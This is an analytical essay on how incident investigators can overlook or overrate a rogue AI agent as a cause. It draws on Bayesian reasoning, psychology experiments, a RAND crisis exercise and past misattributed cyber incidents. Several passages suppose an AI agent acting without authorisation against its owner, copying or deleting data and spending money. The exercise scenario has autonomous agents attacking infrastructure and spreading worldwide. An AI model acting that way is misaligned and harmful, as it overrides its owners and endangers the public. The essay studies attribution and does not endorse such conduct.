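Suppose the lead reads the logs on Monday and first considers an AI as the cause on Thursday. It is not obvious that the logs can count as evidence for that idea. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980, and *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) sets out his reasoning. Once somebody is certain of the evidence E, P(E) and P(E | H) both equal one, where H is the new hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives P(H | E) = P(H), so the evidence does not make the hypothesis more probable. But people do treat old evidence as support for new theories. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and scientists still counted it in the theory's favour.

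Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a way to do this consistently and illustrate it with a food inspector. She thinks that each dish from a clean kitchen has a 1% chance of being infected with salmonella, and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20% chance. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a clean kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is improbable even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

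In their scheme she has a catch-all from the start, with an unknown prior, τ, and the named hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she splits τ into a prior for the strips and a smaller unknown for whatever else she hasn't thought of. She has to choose the prior for the strips as if she had not yet seen the results, for instance from records of how often strips are faulty. She then works out the likelihood of the old results under the new hypothesis and rescales the posteriors, which keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen. An equal prior is high for contaminated strips, but even with a prior of 1 in 1,000 they would still be about six times more probable.

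The lead can follow the same steps. When he adds the AI to his list on Thursday, criminals stay ahead of a state by seven to three, and only their combined probability changes. Because τ has no fixed value, he also avoids Earman's worry that the catch-all will run out of probability. However, his posteriors are always relative to the current list. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge this drawback and think the approach is worth it.

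The scheme has another drawback. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that it loses the standard method's guarantee that someone who keeps collecting evidence will eventually converge on the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis was on the list. The paper offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of the guarantee. An incident team will close its case long before such a guarantee matters, but an investigator who may add a suspect after seeing the evidence can tailor the suspect to fit. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* warns that a theory drawn partly from the data may overfit them, so that its supporters overestimate how probable the data were under it. The lead's 0.5 for the AI could easily be such an overestimate, because he chose it after reading the logs.

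### Why "a sophisticated state" fits everything

Vagueness can also make an explanation seem better than it is. Somebody who blames "a sophisticated state" can treat an intruder's care as professionalism and his carelessness as an attempt to look like an amateur. They can call it espionage if he stole data, and preparation for a later attack if he took nothing. Nothing the lead finds could count against this explanation, so everything may seem to support it.

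The mistake is to give the vague explanation the likelihood of whichever version fits best. As Jaynes shows in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, the likelihood of a broad hypothesis is the weighted average of the likelihoods of its specific versions:

P(E | H) = w₁ × P(E | H₁) + w₂ × P(E | H₂) + … + wₙ × P(E | Hₙ)

H₁ to Hₙ are the versions of H. Each weight w is the probability of that version if H is true, so the weights sum to one. A category that covers many kinds of behaviour spreads its probability over all of them, which leaves less for any one.

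The invented 0.002 for a state could be an average. Suppose "state" covers twenty equally probable kinds of operation. One of them, a hurried theft of shipping data, would produce the freight company's evidence with a probability of 0.04, and the other nineteen would practically never produce it. The average is 0.04 / 20, or 0.002. If the lead thinks only of the hurried theft, he may use 0.04 while keeping the prior of 0.15 for states in general. The state's posterior on his original list then jumps from 27% to 88%, although he has learned nothing new. If he uses 0.04, he needs to combine it with the prior for the hurried theft alone, which is 0.15 / 20, or 0.0075. The state's posterior is then 27% again.

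"Rogue AI" is at least as vague. An agent might copy a database, delete one, send a thousand emails or spend its owner's money. The lead chose 0.5 because he imagined an agent that did roughly what this one did. If only one in a hundred rogue agents would behave like that, and the rest would almost never produce this evidence, the likelihood for "rogue AI" is 0.005. With a prior of 0.001, the probability of rogue AI then falls below half a percent, instead of 31%. This is a serious objection to careless use of the worked example. The only remedy is to describe the AI as specifically as the other suspects and to match the prior to that description.

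### The case for the usual suspects

Common causes are usually the correct explanation because they are common. If the evidence is equally probable under two explanations, the likelihood ratio is one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. On the invented priors, if an incident looks like ordinary theft, criminals are about 700 times more probable than a rogue AI, which has a prior of 0.001. An investigator who always blamed criminals in such cases would save a lot of time, and the real culprit would very rarely be an AI.

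Exotic explanations are also too easy to find. In a discussion of tests on coin tosses, Schiffels (2017) describes what Jaynes called the "sure-thing hypothesis", that the data had to come out exactly as they did. It gives any data a likelihood of one, so no real explanation can fit the data better, and Schiffels would give it a prior of zero. Most incidents have a less extreme equivalent. An investigator who is free to decide afterwards what the AI was trying to do can attribute a strange login time, a misspelt file name and a nine-minute pause to it.

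*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a principled way to penalise such stories. It notes that Bayes' rule doesn't specify the prior for a hypothesis that somebody made up to fit the data. It assigns a prior of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. A story that specifies every odd detail needs a long program, and each extra bit halves its prior. Nobody can calculate K for a real incident, but an investigator can at least become more suspicious each time an explanation needs another special assumption.

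Jaynes makes the best case for ordinary explanations in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, another part of his textbook. In a reported experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance would give about 7,420. If telepathy and chance are the only possibilities, the probability of telepathy is so close to one that it has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Jaynes still did not believe it, because the calculation omits recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and fraud. Each could produce the same results about as easily as telepathy could, and he thought each more probable to begin with. More striking results would have made him more confident that something was wrong with the experiment.

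In that case the missing explanations were the ordinary ones. When a low total probability shows that a list may be incomplete, the missing cause could be an ordinary one just as easily as a rogue AI. The lead's likelihood for criminals assumed a thief working by hand. Suppose he adds a human-directed AI attack, with a prior of 0.01, and judges it as likely as a rogue AI to produce the evidence. The rogue AI, with a prior of 0.001, then drops from a posterior of 31% to about 8%, and the human-directed attack rises to 76%. Anyone who thinks the defaults have failed has to check for a missing ordinary cause before blaming an AI that acted alone.

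Jaynes admits that this reasoning can reject something true. When the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore, because sightings were rare and the idea of stones falling from the sky seemed preposterous. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague reported a method of analysing signals that improved on the old one by orders of magnitude. Other researchers found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. The pair eventually won them over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on their own data. The freight company can't check its case so directly, because the research firm has the records that would settle the matter.

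## Experiments and exercises on missing explanations

The incident lead left the AI off his list of suspects, and the directors could not tell this from the percentages he showed them. He might still have noticed the omission by asking what else could have happened. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well people notice that a list of causes is incomplete, mostly by asking about broken-down cars and sick patients. People notice some of what is missing, but usually much less than they should. Experiments on this with security analysts seem to be very rare, so applying the results to the freight company means extrapolating from other kinds of work.

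### The car that would not start

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram with a branch for each type of cause, to show how a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that fails to start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Most branches listed specific faults, such as corroded terminals or a cracked cylinder head.

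The researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

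In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% of the delays to "other" and 39% to starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students who never saw those three branches should have given "other" about 46.8%, because it was the only place left for such faults, but they gave it 14%. The paper also reports results for professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

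| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share they should have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share of the probability to the branches that remained. When the ignition branch and its two neighbours were removed, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%, and for the fuel system from 19% to 31%. The freight company's lead did much the same when he divided all the probability among criminals, states, insiders and faults.

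The right-hand column of the table comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups gave inconsistent answers, but not which group was more accurate.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" as lay people to the missing branches, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. Both groups of mechanics were small, so some of the difference could be chance. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still did not adjust fully.

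This is mildly reassuring about experienced investigators, but if experience helps by supplying remembered cases, it may not help much with a cause they have never seen. A mechanic has seen plenty of ignition faults and can recall them when the diagram leaves them out, whereas a security analyst with 15 years of experience has spent nearly all of it on thieves, spies, careless colleagues and bad software.

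A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. Leaving out large parts of the tree made little difference to how complete people thought it was, so an investigator may not sense that a list of explanations is too short.

### Forgetting, relabelling or trusting the list

Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. On this account, a student who sees no ignition branch doesn't think of ignition faults. Other researchers disputed whether forgetting fully explained the result.

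Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people also redefine the categories that remain. For example, the fault tree listed defective wiring under ignition. Someone who sees no ignition branch might still think of defective wiring but count it as a battery problem. They would then have a defensible reason for keeping "other" small, without having forgotten anything.

People may also trust whoever drew the diagram. The instructions described the branches as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably infer that anything unlisted was minor. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate these explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed which causes people came up with, to isolate the effect of availability.

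The dispute matters for incident forms because each explanation suggests a different fix. If analysts forget about AI agents, adding a line for them will help. If they remember agents but count them as "external attackers", the form should define which category agents belong in. If they assume that an official list must include every serious suspect, someone should tell them that the list was written before agents could break into systems. A team could easily need all three fixes, because the same analyst can make different mistakes at different times.

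Availability can also make people overestimate a rare cause. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judged how often people died of 41 causes. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. For example, they thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates correlated with the number of deaths two newspapers had reported from each cause (about 0.70), although newspapers may follow public concern as well as shape it.

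The fault-tree experiments support the claim that people give too little weight to unlisted causes, but they do not show that AI will always be the neglected cause. Rogue AI has had a lot of press coverage since the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. An analyst who has read about it may suspect an agent too readily, while one who missed the news may never think of one.

### What happens when someone names the possibility

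Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around effects like these, which they published as *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the case for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

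P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A₁ and A₂ are separate possibilities that together make up A, the theory adds:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out what a category contains, or "unpacking" it, usually makes the category seem more probable. Unpacking may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw more attention to ones they already had in mind.

Some invented numbers show how this could work at the freight company. Suppose "criminals" has a support of 60 in the lead's mind and "something else" has 20, so he judges criminals to be 75% likely. A colleague then asks him to consider an AI agent, a supplier's mistake and anything else separately, and these get 15, 15 and 10. Support for the alternatives has risen from 20 to 40, so his estimate for criminals falls to 60%, although nobody has found new evidence.

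In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. The doctors read about a 22-year-old actress with twelve hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also gave probabilities for appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

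With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" category totalled 69%. The two figures should have been equal, since they cover the same diseases. Gastroenteritis, which appeared on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

These doctors did much better than the students with the car. They gave half the probability to the catch-all, presumably because many of them noticed that appendicitis was missing. An investigator who knows that an obvious suspect is missing can likewise give the catch-all more probability. This is harder when the missing suspect comes to mind less readily than appendicitis does for a patient with pain on the right side.

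People can also overrate a suspect when they consider it on its own. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. A manager who asks an investigator "how likely is it that criminals did this?" puts the investigator in a similar position, because the question names one suspect and leaves the others vague.

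When the researchers asked medical students about the same patient, half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, or 99% in total, so the earlier result was not simply a habit of overrating whatever the question was about. Here there were only two possibilities, both fairly specific, so there was no broad category to unpack.

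Wording also changed what people decided to do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. An incident lead makes similar choices about which logs to save and whom to call. Naming an AI system as a suspect might prompt him to ask the cloud provider for the research firm's records before anyone deletes them, even if he still thinks criminals are more likely.

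The experiments don't show whether 50% or 69% was closer to the truth, because the patients were fictional and the experiments measured whether judgements were consistent. Somebody who wanted to make rogue AI look likely could list five detailed stories about agents beside a single line for "criminals". Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which would mean also splitting criminals into extortionists, data thieves and so on.

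Unpacking a category can also lower the probability people assign to it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported this effect in 1999 for categories broken down into components that all seemed unlikely. If the freight company's directors think the idea of a rogue agent is absurd, naming it as the example of "something else" could make them take the whole category less seriously.

### Thinking of a cause unaided

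The researchers in these experiments chose which possibilities to show, but the freight company's lead had to think of them himself. A 1979 study by Gettys and Fisher found that people looked for new hypotheses when fresh data made their existing ones implausible. This fits the earlier advice to become suspicious when the evidence is surprising under every explanation on the list.

It also suggests why the freight case would not have prompted a search. The two halves of the incident were recorded in separate tickets, each with a plausible explanation, and nothing would have looked odd until somebody put the tickets together.

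Once people start looking, they tend to stop too soon. In 1982, Mehle used another set of car faults and found that experts and novices both produced incomplete lists of causes and were too confident in them. Asking an analyst whether she has thought of everything is therefore a weak safeguard.

Slovic and colleagues found similar overconfidence in simpler judgements. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time. The study did not test incident reports, but readers may need to be similarly cautious when a lead writes "almost certainly criminal".

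### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for keeping analysts from settling on a favourite explanation. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, explain that ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes.

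ACH appears in official US and British handbooks for analysts, but Dhami and colleagues found little earlier research on whether it works. They randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem in which some hypotheses were much more probable than others from the start. Those who used ACH were less likely to take the relevant base rates into account. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that the ACH group's probability estimates were also less coherent and marginally less accurate.

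Whitesmith tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on an intelligence scenario in 2019. The method did not reduce confirmation bias, and the order in which people received the evidence still affected how they interpreted it.

These results are discouraging, but they concern how people weigh hypotheses, and the worry about rogue AI is mainly that people won't consider it as a hypothesis at all. In the fifty-person experiment, the researchers gave the analysts their hypotheses. This was a sensible way to measure accuracy, which requires a known correct answer, but it meant that no one could fail by leaving out the true cause. Even if ACH had performed perfectly, the experiment could not have shown that analysts who use it make complete lists of hypotheses.

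ACH begins with analysts brainstorming possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. This could help at the freight company if one of those colleagues knew about AI agents. After that step, the table has no further safeguard against a missing hypothesis.

Adding a column for rogue AI creates the opposite problem. If the analyst counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, this one has an unfair advantage, because it is so vague that hardly anything is inconsistent with it. ACH doesn't require analysts to state the priors that would normally correct for this, and Dhami and colleagues note that its results depart from Bayes' rule when the priors are far from equal. So ACH could easily lead one team to miss a rogue AI and another to find one that isn't there, depending on whether anyone at the brainstorm suggested the hypothesis.

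### Officials and the "Robot Insurgency"

RAND, a US research organisation, has come closest to watching officials face an attack by an unidentified AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency", run four times starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants in total included seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis.

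In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The briefing did not say who was responsible. All four groups discussed who might be responsible, and their suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each one, or which suspect players named first.

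The organisers then moved the scenario forward a week and told the players that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players changed their plans because of this announcement, so the exercise provides no evidence about which clues might have persuaded them to blame an AI.

The exercise also doesn't show that officials would think of an AI in a real crisis. RAND ran it as part of a series on artificial general intelligence and first looked for government players in offices that dealt heavily with AI policy. The scenario for the first half already included the option of shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. All of this would have strongly prompted participants to think of a rogue AI, whereas a duty analyst at a freight company gets no such prompting.

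The exercise is more informative about the consequences of blaming the wrong attacker. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States might have to act first to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Assuming by default that a hostile state was responsible could therefore make an enemy of the country whose help they would most need against a rogue AI.

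They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The freight company's equivalent was disabling the stolen account. But a government deciding whether to mobilise its forces can't rely on such measures alone, and the players in all four runs wanted a faster way to attribute AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which matters a great deal if the culprit is an agent that nobody told to attack.

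Some well-informed people raised these considerations when they talked through a crisis. An experiment could show what caused them to think as they did by changing one thing for some participants and not for others. RAND instead gave all four groups essentially the same story, with small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. No group played a version in which the culprit turned out to be China, or one in which the players were the first to mention AI. The players also talked to each other, so one person who suggested an AI could have influenced the rest of the group, and the fifty players' views can't be treated as independent observations.

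A later set of exercises has a similar limit. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The scenario identified the people directing the AI, so the officials did not need to work out whether anyone was in charge of it.

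The missing experiment would not be hard to run with security analysts. Researchers could give them the logs from a case like the freight company's and ask what happened. Some analysts would answer on a form listing the usual suspects and "other", some on the same form with "AI agent acting without authorisation" added, and some on a blank page. The blank pages would show how many analysts think of an AI unprompted, and comparing the two forms would show how much the added option changes their answers. The researchers would also need to include ordinary thefts, because an analyst who always blames an AI would get the freight case right but misjudge most of her real cases.

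## Earlier incidents blamed on the wrong kind of cause

Investigators outside the laboratory have made mistakes similar to those in the fault-tree and hospital experiments, but with more at stake, including prison sentences. In the five incidents below, all from before AI agents, people suspected the wrong kind of cause, such as a foreign state instead of teenagers or theft instead of a software bug. These mistakes took between two weeks and about twenty years to correct.

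### Intruders from an unexpected place

In August 1986, the computer accounts at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, were off by 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. A discrepancy that small looks like a programming error. The job of explaining it went to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer on his second day as systems manager, according to Sifton's *Hunt the hacker*.

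*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how somebody added a user account without a billing address at Stoll's laboratory. Soon afterwards, the US National Computer Security Center reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the Center's computers. Staff deleted the account, but then caught someone acting as a system manager and trying to change the accounting records.

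That ruled out an accounting error. The staff then suspected a student prankster from the nearby University of California, a sensible guess for an open computer system next to a campus. This explanation was also wrong, and it lasted longer. Several clues did not fit a Berkeley student. Delays on the network suggested that the intruder was overseas, he used a different version of Unix commands from the one common at Berkeley, and some of his passwords were German. Stoll wrote that each clue was "baffling given our mind-set". The intruder's hours were consistent with either explanation. He was most active around noon in California, which is a plausible time for a student but is also mid-evening in Germany.

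The laboratory was able to trace the intruder because it let him carry on and printed out everything he typed. Network operators and telephone companies followed his connections through a defence contractor in Virginia and, later, to Germany. He never stayed connected long enough for technicians to find the telephone line, so the staff planted invented files about a US missile-defence programme. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. The effort took nearly a year. In March 1989 West German authorities announced the arrests of three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets. Stoll concedes that it might have been reasonable simply to fix the security hole and change the passwords. The staff might then have gone on believing that the intruder was a student.

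In 1998, intruders got into at least eleven of the US Defense Department's unclassified systems in an episode known as Solar Sunrise, and the department looked too far away for the culprits. According to a National Security Archive briefing on declassified files (2023), officials wondered about Iraq because the intruders were concentrating on military systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections. Some of the intruders' traffic also passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. In a memo dated 18 February, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), the FBI told its field offices that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns.

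After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who was guiding them. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise*, a declassified account of the case, records that agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, using a warrant based partly on a court-ordered data wiretap. Both confessed in front of their parents.

Officials were right to check their suspicion of Iraq, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked. The traffic through the Emirates could have started anywhere, and any break-ins that month would have coincided with the crisis in the Gulf, whoever carried them out.

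### Sabotage and breakdown

Saboteurs can also make their work look like a breakdown. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, a program called Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges until they failed, while the control room received normal readings. The centrifuges were fragile and often broke anyway, so extra failures would not have stood out.

US officials told David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012 that they had wanted the plant's engineers to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. They said this worked when the attacks began in 2008, although the engineers also shut down whole groups of centrifuges to look for sabotage. The officials had an interest in making the operation sound clever, and Iran has published little about what its engineers believed, so the cause they first blamed is less certain here than in the other cases.

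The program eventually spread beyond the plant. In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus found it on an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting. Over the following months, researchers worked out that it targeted centrifuges.

In Illinois a year later, investigators mistook a breakdown for sabotage. *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) describes how a water pump failure at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District in November 2011 came to be reported as a Russian cyberattack. A repairman checking the control system's logs found a five-month-old login from a Russian internet address, next to the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. The district told the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the information reached an Illinois intelligence centre staffed by state police and federal agencies.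 On 10 November the centre reported that an intruder from Russia had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out. It also treated recent glitches in the remote access system as signs of the intrusion.

Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the water district rang and asked him to look at some data. He logged in without mentioning where he was. The investigators saw his username and assumed somebody had stolen his password. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," he told Zetter, but the investigators didn't ring him.

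The story leaked, and the Associated Press (2011) described a minor panic after a blogger wrote about it. The intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security repeated the claim in a briefing to Congress, according to the Wired article *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*.

The department's own emergency team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, was more careful. It learned of the report on 16 November, found nothing in the first log file to support it, and sent people to the plant. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) corrected the account on 23 November. The team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia. They were still analysing why the pump had failed, but Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs showed an electrical or mechanical fault. He blamed the glitches on an old computer and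 another contractor's changes to the network.

### Software errors prosecuted as theft

The error with the worst consequences involved Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office, a state-owned British company, installed it in its branches from about September 1999. Postmasters, who ran most of the branches under contract, could be liable for money missing from their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, bugs in Horizon sometimes made the accounts show a loss when no money was missing.

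The Post Office blamed the postmasters. From 2000 to the autumn of 2013, it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, treating Horizon data as proof of losses that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some of them after 2013. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. About 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist, and many lost their businesses. The Post Office named 13 people whose families say they took their own lives because of Horizon. Williams could not definitively determine whether Horizon caused those deaths, but he considers it a real possibility.

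The prosecutors argued that Horizon showed money was missing, and that somebody dishonest must therefore have taken it or covered up the loss. The second claim was hasty, because branch staff also make honest mistakes, and the inquiry accepts that these caused some shortfalls. But the first claim was the more serious error, because once investigators accepted that the loss was real, they had ruled out a software fault and were only looking for what had happened to the money. They could interview the postmaster thoroughly without testing whether any money was missing, and if they failed to find it, they could suppose that the postmaster had hidden or spent it.

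Because the error appeared as a cash loss, it also looked as if somebody had gained, which made a software fault seem less likely.

The Post Office and the courts also handled these cases in ways that produced misleading evidence of guilt. Williams thinks it very likely that many people faced charges of both theft and false accounting. A theft conviction would probably have meant immediate imprisonment, so lawyers often had good reason to advise a guilty plea to false accounting. Postmasters whom the Post Office suspended and later reinstated usually had to accept liability for the shortfall. Innocent people under this pressure had strong reasons to plead guilty or pay, so neither a plea nor a repayment was good evidence that any money had gone missing, even though either would look like an admission to someone reading the files later.

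Nobody at the freight company thought of an AI agent, but in the Post Office case people named the correct cause from the beginning. Postmasters started complaining about false data almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon, and some Fujitsu employees had known before then that it could produce such data. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this too. For practical purposes, he writes, the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". He has left the evidence for this finding to a later volume. Adding "software fault" to a list of possible causes would have done little good, because the Post Office was investigating the losses itself, had chosen the software, and would have undermined its own prosecutions by admitting that the software was unreliable.

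The cases were also easier to misread when viewed one at a time. A single shortfall could well be theft, but a fault in shared software would lead unrelated branches across the country to report losses they couldn't explain. Williams is sure that the vast majority of the people the Post Office investigated had no previous experience of criminal investigation or prosecution. That doesn't prove any one of them innocent, but so many apparent first offenders using the same new system should have made investigators suspect the system.

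The Post Office held its position despite the acquittals and support for the postmasters from members of Parliament. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants eventually sued together. In 2019, some twenty years after Horizon's introduction, the judge accepted their main arguments, but many of the convictions stood for longer. In 2024, public outrage over a television drama about the campaign led to legislation exonerating those convicted, according to the Southern Riverina News' *suffering of uk post office scandal laid bare in report*. By then the inquiry was well under way. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Information sheet for media* (2025).

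### How the corrections came about

| Case | First label | Evidence behind it | True cause | Time to correction | What forced the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 1986 | Accounting error, then a student prank | A 75-cent discrepancy; an open system near a campus | An intruder in Germany, later linked to alleged sales to the Soviets | Soon for the accounting error; nearly a year for the full trace | Recorded keystrokes, planted files and a telephone trace |
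| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Possible Iraqi attack | Gulf crisis, military targets, traffic through the Emirates | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | About three weeks | A wiretap, searches and confessions |
| Natanz, from 2008 | Equipment failure, by US officials' account | Fragile centrifuges and normal readings | Sabotage by Stuxnet | About two years | The program spread and outsiders analysed it |
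| Curran-Gardner, 2011 | Russian hack | A login from Russia under a contractor's name | A pump failure and an authorised login | 13 days after the first report | A site visit, the logs and the contractor's account |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Theft, false accounting or fraud | Shortfalls in the software's own accounts | Software errors | About 20 years to the court ruling | A group lawsuit |

In each case, somebody had to obtain evidence that the first explanation had not taken into account, or make an organisation face evidence it had rejected. At Berkeley this meant recording the intruder for months, and in Illinois it meant talking to one contractor. ICS-CERT may also have found the Illinois report easier to correct because it had not written it, whereas the Post Office would have had to admit that its own prosecutions were unsafe. Five cases are too few to show that independence makes corrections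 faster, but it could plausibly explain some of the difference between 13 days in Illinois and 20 years at the Post Office.

### What five chosen cases can support

These errors are known only because somebody corrected them. If the postmasters had lost their lawsuit, Horizon might not be on this list, and the convictions would still count as ordinary theft and fraud. Other mistakes may still be uncorrected. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that a 2024 review found that Capture, software some branches used before Horizon, was likely to be faulty too, and that the government has now announced an investigation into pre-Horizon software. The UK benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) described delays in reviewing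 those cases. The correction times in the table are therefore probably shorter than is typical, because errors that take decades to correct are more likely to be missing from it.

The cases also can't show how often investigators choose the wrong category, because they were selected for that mistake. A random selection of incidents would presumably include many thefts that really were thefts. The mistakes don't all favour dull explanations either. In Solar Sunrise and at Curran-Gardner, people suspected something more dramatic than the truth. An investigator could wrongly suspect an AI agent in the same way that people wrongly suspected a Russian hacker at Curran-Gardner.

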